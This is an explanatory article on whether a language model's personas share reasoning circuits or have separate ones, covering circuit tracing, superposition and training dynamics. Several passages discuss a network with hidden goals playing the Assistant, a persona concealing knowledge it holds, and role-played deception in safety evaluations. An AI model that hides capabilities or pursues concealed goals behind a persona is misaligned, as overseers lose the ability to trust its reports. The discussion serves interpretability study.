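# Whether a Language Model's Characters Share One Set of Reasoning Circuits or Have Their Own

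## What it means for characters to share or own circuits

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its training text has many authors and speakers, so the same network can write as a schoolteacher, a ten-year-old or a villain. Researchers call these speakers personas, or characters. The default character in chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT is a helpful assistant. When two characters solve the same problem, the network may use one internal mechanism for both, or it may have a mechanism that only one of them uses. Researchers have to test trained networks to find out which happens, and how often.

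Two characters can easily differ in their dispositions (what they tend to do) without differing in their capabilities (what they are able to do). For example, a villain who lies about a sum may add just as well as an honest bookkeeper. A difference in what two characters say is therefore weak evidence of a difference in what they can do.

### How a language model produces text

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and produces one new token at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which part of a language model might count as a mind, summarizes how they work. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer.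 The attention layer is made up of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head compares a "query" from the current position with "keys" stored at earlier positions and copies content from the positions that match best. The MLP layer then works on each position separately, using many neurons, simple units that each add up their inputs and pass on a number. Both layers add their results to the vector. After the last block, the network converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

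The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit responds to each of its inputs. Training fixes them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The model processes an 11-token text in 11 passes through the same weights. If a chatbot switches from teacher to villain halfway through a conversation, its weights stay the same, but the activity inside the network changes because the text so far is different.

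Developers usually train a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, points out that predicting such text well requires modeling the people in it. In the essay's example story, Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference, and David, who secretly wants the same job, writes a lukewarm one. To continue the story plausibly, a network has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows.

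Post-training produces the Assistant, the persona users normally talk to. Developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the weights so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful, accurate and harmless. The model can still produce other speakers or simply continue a text. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, the model continued the line as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file instead of writing a poem.

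### Features and circuits

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that models learn their own strategies during training and that their developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do. Interpretability researchers try to recover those strategies afterwards.

Single neurons are a poor unit for this work because most of them take part in many unrelated functions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, the overlapping storage of more concepts than there are neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the network's activity, or patterns across many neurons, that each represent one concept or function. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of the text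 "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head carries the feature for "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where MLP layers combine the two names and retrieve the feature "plays basketball". Another head carries this feature to the last position, where it raises the probability of "basketball".

*Circuit Tracing* describes one way to find such paths. The researchers train a more readable substitute for the MLP neurons, then trace how its features affect one another on a given prompt. The resulting attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by suppressing features in that model and seeing how the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Any comparison of two characters' circuits that relies on this method will therefore be incomplete too.

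### Two characters add 36 and 59

One of the circuits that Lindsey and colleagues mapped adds two-digit numbers. Given 36 + 59, the network works along two pathways at once. One pathway estimates the sum, with features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" that works like an entry in a memorised table and leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but they found no such procedure in the circuit they had mapped. A character's account of its own reasoning is therefore not reliable evidence of which circuit produced the answer.

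Suppose the model plays an accountant and then a schoolchild, and both answer 95. Saying they "share a circuit" could mean that the same neurons are active, that the same weights produce the answer, or that the network follows the same algorithm in both cases. Some of these can be true while others are false, as a toy version with two neurons shows.

Suppose each character has its own signal for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". The accountant's signal enters both neurons with a weight of 1, and the accountant's output is the sum of their activities. The schoolchild's signal enters neuron 1 with a weight of 1 and neuron 2 with a weight of −1, and the schoolchild's output is neuron 1's activity minus neuron 2's. An output of 2 means "say a number ending in 5", and an output of 0 has no effect.

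| Situation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Accountant's output | Schoolchild's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accountant speaks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Schoolchild speaks | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Accountant speaks, neuron 1 off | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Schoolchild speaks, neuron 1 off | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Both circuits use both neurons, so they overlap completely if one counts neurons. Each has four weights of its own, two going in and two coming out, so if one counts weights they do not overlap at all. They are separate computations that happen to run through the same two units, and they follow the same algorithm, since each looks up the same entry in the same table. (Real neurons respond non-linearly, which this example leaves out, so real circuits that overlap like this interfere with each other more.)

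The lower half of the table matters for experiments because switching off neuron 1 halves the correct output for both characters. An experimenter who saw only that result might conclude that they share a circuit. But changing only the weight from the accountant's signal into neuron 1 would damage the accountant's output and leave the schoolchild's unchanged.

Alternatively, all the characters could share a single addition circuit, with the same weights, and the schoolchild could still answer 85 because children forget to carry. The network would then need a persona signal, which is internal activity that encodes who is speaking and adjusts the answer accordingly. The schoolchild's wrong answer would reflect a disposition of the character, and the capability to add correctly would still be there.

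In an ordinary transformer every token passes through every weight, so all characters trivially share all the weights. (Mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many MLP subnetworks, are a partial exception.) It is more useful to ask which weights affect the answer. If two characters' addition depends on the same weights, improving it in one improves it in the other. Characters with separate copies of the same algorithm would add equally well now, but further training could make one better than the other.

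### The rival views and what they predict

On the shared-circuit view, all personas use the same reasoning circuits, and a persona signal changes only how they are used. Beckmann and Butlin hypothesize this in a footnote, reasoning that a network of fixed size can represent more if it reuses circuits and reserves only a few directions for what varies between personas. On the separate-circuit view, at least some personas have reasoning circuits that no other persona uses. A single persona with its own planning circuit would refute the shared-circuit view in its strict form, but finding shared circuits, however many, would not quite rule out the separate-circuit view.

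Beckmann and Butlin's main text is more compatible with separate circuits than the footnote is. They describe persona vectors, directions in activity that correspond to traits such as "evil", as gates that open some of the many inferential paths a network holds. A gated path is a shared circuit if several characters can use it once the gate is open, and a private one if it only ever runs for one character.

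Characters may also share a core of circuits and each add some of their own. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports something like this among features. The personas that a model adopts in role-play kept a core of features associated with the Assistant and added others specific to the character, while characters in written stories lacked that core. These features concern identity and traits, however, so the result does not show where the reasoning happens. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar division in behaviour. In its testbed, characters that differed only in their persona specification were equally accurate but noticeably different to talk to. A shared core would explain this, but so would separate circuits of equal quality, and behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two.

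Four kinds of test can. The table gives what each view predicts when two personas carry out the same reasoning task.

| Test | Shared circuits | Separate circuits | Shared core with additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap of parts | About as high between personas as within one | Clearly lower between personas | High for reasoning, lower for manner and character-specific knowledge |
| Damage from ablation (switching parts off) | The skill fails in every persona | The skill fails in one persona and survives in the others | Depends on whether the damage hits the core or an addition |
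| Leakage from training | A skill or error trained into one persona appears in the others | It stays where training put it | Depends on which part the training altered |
| Change with model size | Overlap holds steady or rises | Overlap falls as room for private circuits grows | The core stays common while the additions multiply |

Researchers usually measure overlap as intersection over union, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of parts in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 parts each and share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43. That figure means little on its own, because two different prompts to the same character also produce circuits that match imperfectly. Overlap between characters therefore has to be compared with overlap within a single character. The result also depends on which parts are counted, since the accountant and the schoolchild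 had an overlap of 1 by neurons and 0 by weights.

Ablation would give strong evidence of separate circuits if switching off one set of parts ruined the accountant's addition but spared the schoolchild's, and switching off another set did the reverse. If only one character is affected, the experimenter may simply have disabled the persona signal, so that the model no longer sounds like a schoolchild but adds as well as ever. The experiment therefore has to measure addition separately from how the character sounds.

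Leakage can be misleading evidence about whether characters share a circuit. Training the schoolchild to give a wrong sum might leave a shared addition circuit unchanged and attach a condition to its output, such as "if the child is speaking, subtract ten". The error would then not spread to other characters, even though they all use the same circuit. Training could also alter neurons that two separate circuits both use, which could damage both circuits and cause leakage between characters that don't share one.

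How sharing should change with model size depends on why networks share circuits. If they share only because their capacity is limited, larger models should share less. If training favours general mechanisms for other reasons, sharing should persist or increase as models grow. A drop in overlap with size would therefore be evidence against the second explanation, but it would not show that small models have separate circuits.

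### The persona selection model

Much of the vocabulary in this discussion comes from the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in an essay published in February 2026. It holds that a language model learns during pre-training to simulate diverse personas based on the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Post-training then refines the language model's representation of one of them, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with this persona. To predict what a chatbot will do, one should therefore ask what the Assistant, as the network represents it, would do. The account allows for new capabilities. For instance, no persona in the pre-training text could use Anthropic's format for calling software tools, and on this account post-training teaches the language model that the Assistant can.

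The three researchers leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant persona explains, and they set out a range of positions. The positions differ over where agency lies. The researchers roughly define agency as preferring certain outcomes, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring those outcomes about.

On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulation engine with no goals of its own. Post-training may add simple mechanisms such as a content filter, but anything goal-directed comes from the characters. The opposite extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster that commentators often draw behind a friendly mask. On this view, the network itself has goals, possibly alien ones, and plays the Assistant for its own purposes, so it could in principle stop playing that character.

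The "router" view lies in between. Post-training might create a mechanism that chooses which persona to enact, and its choices could serve a goal that none of the personas has. Marks and colleagues imagine a chatbot trained to hold users' attention, in which the network switches to a different personality whenever the user seems likely to get bored. The switching serves to keep the user engaged, although none of the personalities has that goal. Such a router would be crude compared with the personas it selects, and the output would still look like some character's at every moment.

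One experiment shows how hard it is to choose between the shoggoth view and the operating-system view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's side of a conversation in which the user tosses a coin to decide the Assistant's next task. Heads meant a dice problem, which is a kind of task the Assistant prefers, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the set-up, the pre-trained version of the same model typically gave each outcome a probability of around 50%. A defender of the shoggoth view can explain the bias towards heads as the effect of the network's own preferences. A defender of the operating-system view can call it leakage, the spread of a trained trait from the Assistant to other speakers. On either explanation, the result is evidence about a disposition and leaves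 open whether the user and the Assistant reason with the same circuits.

The range of views as a whole concerns who, if anyone, is pursuing goals. Whether characters share circuits is a separate question. Marks and colleagues describe the operating-system view as having "persona submodules" that contain the logic for simulating characters, but they do not say whether each character has its own. Either an operating system or a shoggoth could run every character on one planning circuit. Marks and colleagues do lean towards sharing in one respect, because they argue that post-training mostly reuses machinery for simulating personas that was built in pre-training.

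### A character who does not know and a character who does not tell

An appendix to the essay uses a thought experiment to separate capability from disposition. A pre-trained model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who knows the results and pretends not to. Or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up, in which case no character lies, because Bob does not know the results.

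The two versions can produce identical replies. Lying Alice has a capability that she withholds and Bob lacks, although the network that generates Bob's replies still has the Olympic results in its weights. A persona's inability to do something therefore doesn't show that the model can't do it, and a test based only on the persona's answers may greatly underestimate what the model can do.

Looking inside the network could partly help tell these cases apart. When Alice lies, features for the Olympic results would probably become active and something later in the network would suppress them. With Bob, the retrieval might never start. But the network has to determine that the question falls after Bob's cut-off, and it might do so by retrieving the facts and then blocking them. The circuit that could answer would then run even though Bob, as a character, doesn't know the answer. If characters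 share circuits, many of a character's apparent limits could come from this kind of blocking, and a small change to the persona signal might remove them. A persona limited by weak circuits of its own would need further training to improve.

Some of a character's mistakes come from limits of the underlying model. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have made the character wrong on purpose, or may not know the right answer. The researchers think a chatbot that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" probably does so because the underlying model cannot count them, in which case changing the character would not help.

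These distinctions matter for a common objection to reports of AI misbehaviour, that the model was "only playing a role". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a careful version of it: when researchers elicit lies with a fictional scenario, it is unclear whether the model is attempting strategic deception or following an instruction to play a deceiver. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, argue that the difference affects risk. A role-played deceiver may stop deceiving when the model switches character, and it may not pursue its goals by extreme means if the character it imitates would not. Some critics add that a villain copied from human writing will be no more competent than the humans who wrote it. Whether characters share circuits is relevant to this last claim, which concerns capability rather than disposition. If all characters use the same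 circuits for planning and programming, a villain can draw on everything post-training has added to the Assistant's skills, even if it is only a role. Villains could be much weaker than the Assistant if they depend on circuits of their own, which post-training has seldom exercised.

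## How many separate circuits fit in one network

Beckmann and Butlin argue for the shared-circuit view on the grounds that reusing circuits saves space. A stronger claim would be that a network that plays thousands of characters has to share circuits among them. Whether that is true depends on how many separate circuits fit in the network. Dividing the number of neurons by the size of a circuit can underestimate this number, because one neuron can take part in many circuits.

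### Storing more features than there are neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic studied superposition in networks small enough to inspect weight by weight. Each network had to compress a list of numbers, x, into a shorter list, h, and then recover x. Each number in x represented one feature of an imaginary input. The network computed h = Wx, where each column of W is the direction of one feature in h. It then estimated x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the bias b adds a constant to each output and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

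In the smallest case, a network stores two features in a single number, h. It can do this with weights W = [1, −1] and no bias. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the two outputs are 0.8 and 0. If only the second is active, at 0.8, then h is −0.8 and the outputs are 0 and 0.8. If both are active at 0.8, they cancel and both outputs are 0. Researchers call this kind of error "interference". When each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only one input in 10,000.

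When features were active most of the time, the trained networks gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. As features became sparser (active less often), the networks represented more of them, using directions that were not all perpendicular. In two dimensions, the directions for five equally important sparse features pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

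Which features overlap depends on how often they occur together. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that always appeared together. These features ended up at right angles where there was room, so they did not interfere. In networks trained on features that never appeared together, the features tended to overlap, often pointing in opposite directions as in the two-feature example.

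Features that belong to different speakers are mostly of this second kind. The model may have to represent several characters at once, as in the story of Linda and David, but each token of dialogue normally has only one speaker. Circuits that run only while their character speaks would therefore rarely run together, and they could use the same neurons with little interference. So superposition weakens the claim that limited space forces characters to share circuits. It also makes characters likely to share neurons, whether or not they share circuits.

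A network whose features share neurons is not necessarily short of space. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. Several features could still share a neuron because the random starting weights happened to favour it for all of them and training preserved the arrangement.

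### Computing costs more than storing

A circuit computes new features from old ones, which takes far more of the network than keeping a stored feature intact for a later layer to use. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved limits for a class of logical tasks in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. In the main task, a network computes many ANDs at once, each of which is true if both features in a particular pair of inputs are present. The number of features that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n, but the number they can compute is at most of order n²/log n.

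The proof is a counting argument. If one network design must be able to produce any m ANDs in any order when given suitable weights, there are at least m! possible orders, and the weights must carry about m log m bits to specify one. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m log m cannot exceed some multiple of n². For n = 10,000, the limit is about 7.5 million ANDs, up to a constant factor that the theory does not fix. This limit applies to designs that must handle every version of the task, and Shi and colleagues point out that a network built for one particular function may be much smaller.

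*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how overlapping neurons can compute whether two inputs, A and B, are both on. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of its inputs are on. To read off "A and B", one averages all the neurons connected to both. If A and B are both on, all of these neurons fire. If only A is on, a neuron in this group fires only if it also connects to another active input, which is rare when few inputs are on at once.

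Small errors remain and would add up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that round the values back to 0 or 1. This lets a network of width w imitate a logical circuit of width about w^1.5, which would be a million for w = 10,000. But such results leave out logarithmic factors, and Shi and colleagues calculate that the omitted factor in one of the bounds is about 25 billion for a million features. The theory therefore shows how capacity grows with network size but doesn't give a usable estimate of a real model's capacity.

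Whole models can also share one set of weights. In 2019 Brian Cheung and colleagues stored several models this way by giving each one a key, such as a random list of +1s and −1s. The software multiplies the input by a key before passing it to the weights. The result is the output of the model that key belongs to, plus noise from the other models, which receive the input with scrambled signs. The earlier two-neuron example worked the same way, with the keys (1, 1) for the accountant and (1, −1) for the schoolchild.

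A persona signal could in principle act as such a key, selecting among separate computations even though all characters used the same neurons and every weight was a sum of contributions from different models. Finding a persona signal therefore doesn't show that the characters share a circuit.

### Packing many small circuits into a large network

A planning circuit would presumably need several layers, each building on the last. The most relevant mathematical model embeds T small circuits in one large network with the same number of layers. Each small circuit has d neurons per layer, and the large network has D. Since Td is greater than D, some circuits must share neurons. At most z circuits are active at once, and the others receive an input of zero.

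The construction copies each neuron of a small circuit onto several neurons of the large network and recovers its value by averaging the copies. Two neurons from the same circuit never share a neuron in the large network, and two neurons from different circuits share at most one. Each weight matrix of the large network is the sum of T small weight matrices, one for each circuit, and each acts on its own set of neurons.

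The first error comes from this overlap. An active circuit shares neurons with many inactive circuits, so the inactive circuits pick up faint false signals. The average squared size of a false signal is about zd/D relative to a true signal. This is the only error in the first layer.

From the second layer on, the inactive circuits disturb the active ones. An inactive circuit has no activity of its own, but its weights are still part of the large matrix. They multiply the false signal and write the result onto their circuit's neurons, a few of which an active circuit also reads. About a fraction d/D of the squared error reaches the active circuit this way, so each inactive circuit contributes about (zd/D) × (d/D). Each contribution is tiny, but nearly T of them add up to about zTd²/D², so the typical error is √(zTd²/D²).

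This noise accumulates in the active circuits, growing roughly with the square root of the number of layers. In the inactive circuits, ReLU resets the activity to zero as long as the noise stays small, so it does not accumulate. Requiring every circuit to work on every input, and not just on average, lowers the maximum number of circuits to order D²/(z²d²), up to logarithmic factors. With z = 1, this roughly means that the small circuits together cannot have more weights than the large network. Doubling z, the number of circuits that run at once, cuts the limit to a quarter.

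An earlier version of the construction reached a similar conclusion from a faulty calculation. The calculation was correct for the noise in a single layer but underestimated how the noise would grow from layer to layer. With the original way of embedding circuits, the noise would have overwhelmed the signal. The corrected version limits the noise by confining each circuit to a small fraction of the neurons. The main conclusion is still that the number of circuits scales with the number of weights, not the number of neurons.

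The researchers later tested the corrected version by setting a network's weights by hand. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 circuits, each four neurons wide. Only 250 such circuits would have fit without sharing neurons. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer if an on/off signal was on.

With one circuit active, the average circuit beat a trivial guess on four of the five rotations, but all 557 circuits did so on only the first two. With two active, all of them did so on only the first rotation, and with three active, at least one circuit failed on the first. The errors also grew faster than the theory predicts. Once noise is strong enough to switch on neurons that should be off, those neurons let through more noise, which switches on even more neurons.

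Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit of D²/d² would have allowed 62,500 circuits here, but problems appeared in the test at less than 1% of that number. The typical-error formula gives 0.09 for this network, and the theory's predictions were accurate where the formula gave less than about 0.06.

### Small routines and whole planners

The table applies the formula to a network with 10,000 neurons per layer and one circuit active at a time. An error of 1 means the noise is as large as the signal. The last column shows how many circuits would fit if none overlapped.

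| Width of each circuit (d) | Number of circuits (T) | Typical error | Fit without overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4,000 | 0.06 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 10 |

If the threshold of 0.06 from the hand-coded test applied here, overlap would increase capacity only for narrow circuits. The network could hold 4,000 overlapping circuits that are 10 neurons wide, compared with 1,000 that each have their own neurons. For circuits 100 neurons wide, it could hold only 40 with overlap and 100 without. The threshold comes from one kind of circuit, and a better design might raise it, but the contrast between narrow and wide circuits follows from the d² in the formula. A network could hold thousands of small routines that each serve one character, such as a rule for a dialect or a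 habit of forgetting to carry the 1. It could hold far fewer whole planners if each is 1,000 neurons wide.

If exactly one circuit is active, noise need not limit how many circuits fit. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) mentions a hand-designed construction by Gibson that handles this case without error. It divides the neurons into blocks and assigns each circuit an ordered pair of blocks. The data move back and forth between them while a strong negative bias silences all the other blocks. Ten blocks of 1,000 neurons give 100 ordered pairs, so about 100 planners would fit, with a little extra width for the signals that choose the blocks. But the planners would use nearly all the weights, leaving almost none for grammar, facts or the network's other tasks.

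The assumption that one circuit runs at a time is also generous. Even when only one character is speaking, the network needs circuits for grammar, facts and keeping track of the conversation at the same time. All of these count towards z, and with ten active, the stricter limit on T falls by a factor of 100.

The network in the corrected construction has no attention layers, and each of its MLP layers replaces the previous layer's output, whereas a transformer's layers add to it. The researchers expect their result to carry over if the circuits are embedded differently. The width of a real planning circuit is also unknown, and it greatly affects how many circuits fit, because a planner 100 neurons wide would take up a hundredth of the space of one 1,000 neurons wide.

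The third assumption, that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, is doubtful for characters. Two characters' planners would do much the same job, so their weights would probably be correlated. Errors from correlated circuits can add up instead of averaging out. The rotation circuits in the hand-coded test also had correlated weights, so the researchers split each circuit's weights into an average over all the circuits and a remainder specific to that circuit. A network that did something like this for its characters would be closer to a shared core with additions for each character than to a set of unrelated circuits.

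### The cost of a copy

Sharing a circuit can save space even when the network has room for separate copies. One way to compare the two options is by description length, the number of values needed to specify the circuits. If a circuit has c parameters, separate copies for K characters take Kc values. A single shared circuit takes c values plus a persona signal for each character, which comes to c + KD if each signal is a list of D numbers.

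A planner that is 1,000 neurons wide and ten layers deep has about 10 million weights. In a network with D = 10,000, separate planners for 100 characters need a billion values. A shared planner needs 10 million plus 1 million for the persona signals, which is about 90 times fewer. For a routine ten neurons wide and ten layers deep, separate copies need fewer values than a shared one. The routine has only 1,000 weights, so 100 copies need 100,000 values, while the persona signals alone would need a million.

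That second comparison overstates the capacity sharing requires if the network needs the persona signals anyway. A signal that already makes the network write like a schoolchild can also adjust many circuits, so the capacity it uses should be counted only once. The signal might also be much simpler than a list of 10,000 unrelated numbers. These refinements hardly matter for large circuits, since sharing already takes less capacity with two characters.

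Whether a billion values is a lot depends on how much a network can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training transformers on random strings. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. They calculated how many bits the trained model saved when used to encode its training data. As they added data, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the additional digits held no extra information.

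Other estimates vary with the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on Morris and colleagues and on an earlier study of made-up biographies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for its own small transformers. Training time is one source of variation. In the biography study, models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit after seeing it 100 times.

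In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that such figures understate how capacity grows. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a given number of random facts, tuning the training for each size. From 45 facts up to 49,920, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, the width does not account for the size of the embedding table, which holds a vector for every entity and relation and grew along with the facts, so the result does not mean that each parameter holds exponentially more. The transformers could also memorize more when the facts followed regular patterns, for example when one fact implied its mirror image, so reuse saved space in these networks.

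The number of bits a network can memorize sets a rough ceiling on how many circuits it can hold, because the weights have to specify whatever the network computes, though memorized data and circuits are not the same thing. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a planner with 10 million weights could take up to 36 million bits to specify, and less if its weights follow a pattern. A hundred such planners would fill a model with a billion parameters but take up a thousandth of a model with a trillion, a size that Basareh and colleagues say transformers are now reaching. Giving each of a million characters its own planner would take ten trillion parameters, more than either model has.

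A network therefore lacks the space for a separate planner for every character the model can write, but it has room for a few, which is all the separate-circuit view requires. The Assistant would be an obvious candidate for its own planner, because the model plays it far more than any other character during post-training.

### What training finds

All these constructions use deliberately chosen weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps, and Shi and colleagues stress that none of the constructions guarantees that training will produce the chosen weights.

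Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs, so it had twice as many functions to compute as neurons. It did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) gives another explanation, which Shi and colleagues summarize. A connection that bypassed the neurons in effect mixed a little of each input into the targets for the other outputs. The network gained its advantage by fitting this mixture, and the advantage disappeared when the experimenters removed the mixture.

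Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then removed the bypass and tried different loss functions. With the usual squared error, the network still computed only half of the functions. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, it learned all 100 functions about equally well. Each function used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. The best alternative without superposition had 26 times the loss.

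The number of neurons and the task were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the scoring rule. Language models are trained with a third rule, which scores the probability they give to the correct next token, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two outcomes that rule favours. It does show that training can leave out some functions even when some setting of the weights would serve them all. A rarely seen character might likewise get no circuit of its own in a network that had room for one.

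The opposite mistake is also possible, because a function can be readable from a network without being part of a circuit the network uses. Hänni and colleagues proved that one can read the AND of every pair of inputs from a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights. An experimenter could therefore find a signal for "the villain is speaking and the plan has failed" in a network that never uses that combination. To show that the villain has a planning circuit, the experimenter would have to change the signal and see the villain's plans change.

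It is unclear how much of their theoretical capacity real language models use. One researcher's very early results from decomposing the weights of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, suggest that a layer rarely has more independent circuit pieces than neurons, while the theoretical maximum would be closer to one circuit per weight. Models may need fewer circuits than their range of knowledge suggests, because related tasks can use the same parts. For instance, one set of neurons could produce "Paris" after both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is".

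If these results hold up, noise may keep the practical limit far below the theoretical one, as the hand-coded test also suggested. A lack of space would then explain why characters share circuits. But training may instead stop adding circuits long before space runs out, in which case the sharing would need another explanation.

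## Why training favours a common pathway, and when it does not

A network with room for several planners may still end up with only one. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the current error. A circuit that many tasks use gets more of these nudges than a circuit that only one task uses, so it tends to learn first. Once it gives the right answers, little error remains to train an alternative. This pressure towards sharing does not depend on a shortage of neurons, so it should also act in networks far larger than their tasks require.

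### A race between pathways

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) works out the mathematics of training for gated deep linear networks. Each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, but gates switch parts of the network on or off for each input. For any fixed setting of the gates, the network is linear, which makes its training simple enough to calculate. Because different inputs open different gates, the network can still compute non-linear functions.

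The main example is a routing task. The network has M groups of input neurons and M groups of output neurons, called domains. On each trial, an item appears on one input domain and the network has to produce the item's properties on one particular output domain, so there are M² possible routes. An item's correct properties are the same on every route. The signal passes through the input weights, then the hidden weights, then the output weights.

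Several arrangements solve this task perfectly. Each route can have a hidden pathway of its own, all routes can run through one common hidden pathway, or small groups of routes can share one. Let P be the number of routes that run through a given hidden pathway. If training covers all M² routes, the weights grow as follows, up to a constant that sets the overall speed:

growth of B₁ = (√P / M²) × B₁B₂ × (S − B₁²B₂D)

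growth of B₂ = (P / M²) × B₁² × (S − B₁²B₂D)

B₁ is the strength of both the input weights and the output weights, which are assumed to be equal. B₂ is the strength of the hidden weights. S measures how strongly the items and their correct properties go together in the data, and D measures how much the inputs vary. The strength of the whole pathway is B₁²B₂, the product of the strengths of its three sets of weights. The last bracket is the remaining error, which reaches zero when B₁²B₂ equals S/D.

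The fractions at the front reflect the share of training examples that each part of the network learns from. With M = 10, there are 100 routes, and each supplies 1% of the examples. A dedicated hidden pathway learns only from its own route's 1%, while a common one learns from every example. A common pathway's input weights for a given domain learn only from that domain's examples, which are 10% of the total.

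| Routes through one hidden pathway (P) | Rate factor for input and output weights (√P/M²) | Rate factor for hidden weights (P/M²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (dedicated) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 100 (fully shared) | 0.1 | 1 |

A fully shared pathway's rate factor is therefore 100 times that of a dedicated pathway in the hidden layer and 10 times in the outer layers. The overall speed also depends on the weights, because each layer's growth is multiplied by the strength of the other layers. If S and D are both 1 and all weights start equally small, solving the equations shows that the shared pathway learns the task about 24 times faster.

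Suppose one network contains a shared pathway and dedicated ones. Its output is the sum of their contributions, so they all learn from the same remaining error. When the shared pathway finishes learning, the weights of a dedicated pathway have grown by only about 4%. The dedicated pathways then stop growing because almost no error is left to correct, even though they could have learned the task and the network had room for them.

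Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also favours sharing, regardless of which pathway forms first. It does so because it favours solutions with small weights. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) derives the effect for simple networks that learn two tasks at once. If a feature contributes with strength a to one task and b to the other, the smallest possible sum of its squared weights is 2√(a² + b²). That sum is about 2.8 for a single feature that serves both tasks at strength 1, but 4 for two separate features. Extending the formula to 100 tasks gives 20 for one shared feature and 200 for 100 separate ones. Sharing reduces the sum only where tasks can use the same feature. When the tasks in the paper's experiments overlapped only partly, the networks reused the features they could and learned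 new ones for the rest.

### Rich and lazy training

The race works as described only if the weights start out small. Small starting weights put training in what researchers call the rich regime, where the network has to build its features as it trains. In the lazy regime, the starting weights are so large that they provide many random features. Training then mostly changes how the network combines these features and hardly alters the features themselves.

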